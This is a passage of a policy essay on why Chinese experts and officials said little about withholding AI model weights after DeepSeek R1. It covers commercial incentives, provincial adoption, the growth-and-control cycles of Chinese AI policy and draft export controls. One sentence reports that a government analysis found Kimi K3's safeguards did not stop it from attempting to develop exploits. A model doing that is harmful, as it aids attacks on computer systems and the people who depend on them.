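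People who feel pressure also seem to change their wording more often than they fall silent. In a survey by Greitens and Truex of scholars who study China, summarised by Inside Higher Ed, 48.9% had described a project differently while in China, 23.7% had shifted a project's focus away from the most sensitive aspects, 15.5% had abandoned a project, and 1.6% had published anonymously. These scholars mostly worked in China as visitors and had other worries, such as visas and access to archives. But if Chinese AI experts behave similarly, pressure after R1 would show up mainly as softer phrasing, such as "tiered governance" in place of "ban", which a count of warnings would miss.

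### Who gains from free models

Baidu and Alibaba both did the opposite of what the commercial explanation predicts, which is that companies selling closed models will warn about the dangers of open release and companies that gain from it will stay quiet. Baidu's Robin Li, who was selling closed models in 2024, attacked open source as "a kind of IQ tax", a price people pay for being foolish, rather than as a danger, according to ChinaTalk. Alibaba, which gains from open release, published an essay that mentioned biological weapons.

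DeepSeek fits better, since it reportedly tested its models for the most serious dangers and published nothing about the results. Webster also gives commercial reasons for some of Alibaba's choices. The company kept the strongest Qwen 3.6 model behind its paid interface in 2026, and he thinks the most likely reason is that Alibaba has a large cloud business and wants customers for its other services. With Qwen 3.8 it resumed publishing weights and sought a share of the revenue from outside firms that run the model, and it could make both decisions without mentioning harm.

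Local governments also had a stake in open-weight models. In a July 2025 Carnegie Endowment paper on the cycles of Chinese AI policy, Scott Singer and Matt Sheehan describe how provinces and state-owned enterprises rushed to adopt DeepSeek's models despite heavy debts. Provincial leaders wanted to attract investment and look competent. Liaoning, for example, aims to build an AI industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027. Provinces can build on free models without training a frontier model of their own, which none could afford.

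Local officials were not warning about open weights before R1, so their silence afterwards is not a change, although an official whose hospitals run on a free model has little reason to ask whether its developer should have published it. Their enthusiasm matters more because it makes caution harder for others to voice. A professor who proposes withholding weights is now proposing to take something away from many local projects, some of which may fund her colleagues.

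### When Chinese models seemed too weak to fear

In 2023 and 2024 Chinese policymakers were more afraid of falling behind than of what their own models might do. In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, the internet regulator drafted rules that would have required developers to ensure that all training data and outputs were true and accurate, which was effectively impossible. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, scholars held roundtables and published articles asking for softer rules, while Baidu and other companies lobbied quietly. The final version in July adopted many of their suggestions.

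Zhang Linghan, later the lead author of the draft law that exempted free open-source AI, titled one analysis "Failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". If the lawyers most interested in regulating AI generally shared that view, that alone explains the lack of calls to withhold weights in 2024. These scholars were also criticising a powerful regulator in public, so they were free to argue at least for lighter rules.

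If the weakness of Chinese models explains the early lack of caution, warnings should grow as the models improve, and broadly they did. A passage in TC260's framework in September 2025 was followed by proposed bans on publishing some weights in 2026, and then by DeepSeek's own release rules that December. The concerns also mostly matched what the models could do. CAICT tested coding models, and the companies that cut abilities in 2026 cut cyber abilities. Charles Li, an analyst at TeamT5, which tracks cyber activity in the region, told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly treats such abilities as strategic assets as Chinese models narrow the gap with American ones.

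Alibaba's researchers are an exception because they raised biological and nuclear misuse in March 2025, before Chinese developers were describing such misuse as imminent. They may have taken the list of dangers from the international debate.

The trend is good evidence that capability mattered, but weaker evidence that it mattered most. American warnings and official attention in Beijing grew over the same period, and both would produce a similar trend. People seem to have worried more about the strength of Chinese models than about their rank. In August 2026 Webster reported a Silicon Valley consensus that the leading open Chinese models were still about six months behind, but the commerce ministry had already begun talks about limits two months earlier.

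### Why Beijing tolerated open releases

The Chinese government could have stopped companies from publishing weights and did not. Webster infers from this that officials judged the risk of DeepSeek V4, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, and he offers reasons drawn partly from conversations with Chinese experts.

Open models brought large benefits. They put Chinese technology into foreign products and may send customers to Chinese cloud companies. They also help start-ups whose limited access to chips makes it hard to serve millions of users while training the next model, because other people can run the published weights on their own machines.

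Webster, by contrast, doubts that officials fear open models as a tool for dissidents. The strongest models can need hardware worth millions of dollars, and anyone who used one to organise a protest would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor messages. Smaller models that imitate the large ones run cheaply, which weakens the hardware argument but not the one about platforms.

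Cyberattacks worry Webster more as a possible trigger. An analysis by the American and British governments rated recent Chinese models well behind the top American ones at attacking computer systems, but it found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to develop exploits. Webster still expects officials to consider more than the model, since attackers also need skill, computing power and a reason to target China, and China was already vulnerable to foreign intelligence services. A disaster that people traced to a Chinese model would be different, because it could bring recriminations like those over Covid.

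A laboratory demonstration that a model could help create a pathogen might also change minds in Beijing. Even then, Webster points out, officials could demand that developers remove dangerous material from training data without restricting open release.

He also thinks that being behind gives officials time, because if American models cause an unexpected disaster, China can block the release of similar models. This works only if the danger becomes visible quickly. Suppose an American company releases a model in January, a Chinese company releases a similar one in July, and investigators first notice serious misuse of the American model in September, two months too late to block the Chinese release.

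Webster is explaining the government's choices, but his reasons could also explain the experts' silence. A scientist who found them convincing would have said little about withholding weights even if nobody had celebrated DeepSeek. Agreement therefore explains that silence at least as well as fear does, and the public record is not enough to tell which explanation is right.

### Confidence and control

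R1 may have had the opposite effect in the long run. In the Carnegie Endowment paper, Singer and Sheehan argue that Chinese AI policy moves between growth and control. Leaders loosen the rules when they feel technologically weak, so that companies can catch up, and tighten them when they feel strong. A weak economy also favors looser rules and a strong one tighter rules, because a government with healthy growth can risk disrupting an industry. Singer and Sheehan divide the years since 2017 into four periods.

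| Period | How leaders saw Chinese AI | Economy | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go-Go Era, 2017 to early 2020 | Still catching up | Growth of about 6.5% a year | Heavy investment, few rules |
| Crackdown Era, 2020 to late 2022 | Level with the United States or ahead in key areas | Growth of 2.3% in 2020, then 8.4% in 2021 | Record fines, a blocked share listing, rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes |
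| Catch-Up Era, late 2022 to early 2025 | Behind, after ChatGPT | Growth of 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment of 21.3% in June 2023 | Softer rules for generative AI |
| Crossroads Era, from early 2025 | At the frontier, after R1 | Weak, with venture capital for AI start-ups down by almost half in early 2025 | Undecided |

Singer and Sheehan's theory starts with the claim that confidence and growth moved in opposite directions for the first time in 2025, but the two had already diverged in the Go-Go Era, when the economy was growing at a healthy 6.5% while leaders thought China was behind. Policy was loose in those years, so confidence seems to have influenced it more than growth did. If the same was true after R1, tighter control should have followed despite the weak economy.

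The government tightened its controls in stages. By July 2025, China had new labelling rules for AI-generated content. Provincial officials were reportedly screening DeepSeek's investors, and some of its employees had surrendered their passports. The draft that would add AI to the export catalogue came in October 2026, 21 months after R1. ChinaTalk notes that in recent years the catalogue had mostly listed technologies in which China dominates world production, such as rare earth processing and magnets, so adding AI is a sign of confidence. Ryan Etzcorn of Ankura China Advisors told The Straits Times that Beijing was targeting industries in which China "holds a growing edge".

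Rising capability could explain the controls on malicious code without any theory of confidence, but not those on solar panels and gene therapy.

The growth half of the cycle is visible too. Global Times' *China's proposed AI tech export controls aim to ensure safety* lists activities the commerce ministry wants to make easy, including open-source releases, computing centres that Chinese companies build overseas, chip production abroad and joint research. The 2026 draft is gentle compared with the Crackdown Era, when regulators wiped out much of the private tutoring industry. It looks like the work of a confident government that still needs its companies to grow.

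This counts against the simple form of (Narrowing), since it means that R1's success eventually gave officials a reason to talk about limits. But Singer and Sheehan also write that Chinese AI companies had fairly wide latitude over their frontier safety policies, and that after R1 they may have become more hesitant to depart from the Party's implicit norms. A company that wanted to be more cautious than Beijing would hesitate just as much as one that wanted to be less cautious. The record of 2026 is consistent with this. Z.AI, Tencent, Moonshot and DeepSeek all became visibly more careful after officials had raised the subject, although stronger models would also have made them more careful.

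### Predictions of a clampdown

Foreign observers expected state control even before R1. In December 2024, The Diplomat (2024) discussed DeepSeek's preview model, R1-Lite, which had beaten OpenAI's o1-preview by 52.5% to 44.6% on a set of advanced mathematics problems. The article argued that Beijing had been relaxed because it thought China was far behind, and that a Chinese lead could change that. The Party's latest plenum had also listed rogue AI among the serious threats to the country, which seemed hard to reconcile with letting anyone with a server run powerful models. The article predicted more intervention, both to help the next DeepSeek and to slow the next OpenAI.

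Soon after R1's release, the newsletter ChinaTalk argued that the government liked open source partly because it reduced dependence on foreign software, as when it backed a Chinese version of Linux in the early 2000s, but that an AI model can spread information and power in a way an operating system does not. Its editor, Jordan Schneider, pointed out that China does not let civilians buy guns, and asked whether the Party would accept open models once one person could use them to cut off a city's electricity.

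He was right about the kind of risk. The commerce ministry's first proposed outright ban on AI of this sort targeted malicious code that could attack critical infrastructure, not chatbots that talk about Tiananmen. He was wrong, or early, about open source itself, for which the ministry promised automatic licences. Neither article gave a date for its prediction, so nothing Beijing did through 2025 could have disproved either one. By July 2026, CNAS could cite official talks about options that included barring public release.

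Webster has grown wary of asking when Beijing will crack down on open models. One of his professors used to compare American scholars who kept asking when a richer China would become democratic to people waiting for Godot, who never arrives in Samuel Beckett's play. Webster suspects he and others may be making a similar mistake. The comparison is a little unfair to the forecasters, since the October draft, which appeared two months after his essay, would give officials a legal way to hold a model back. But they had mostly predicted that Beijing would turn against openness, and so far it has only prepared to make exceptions.
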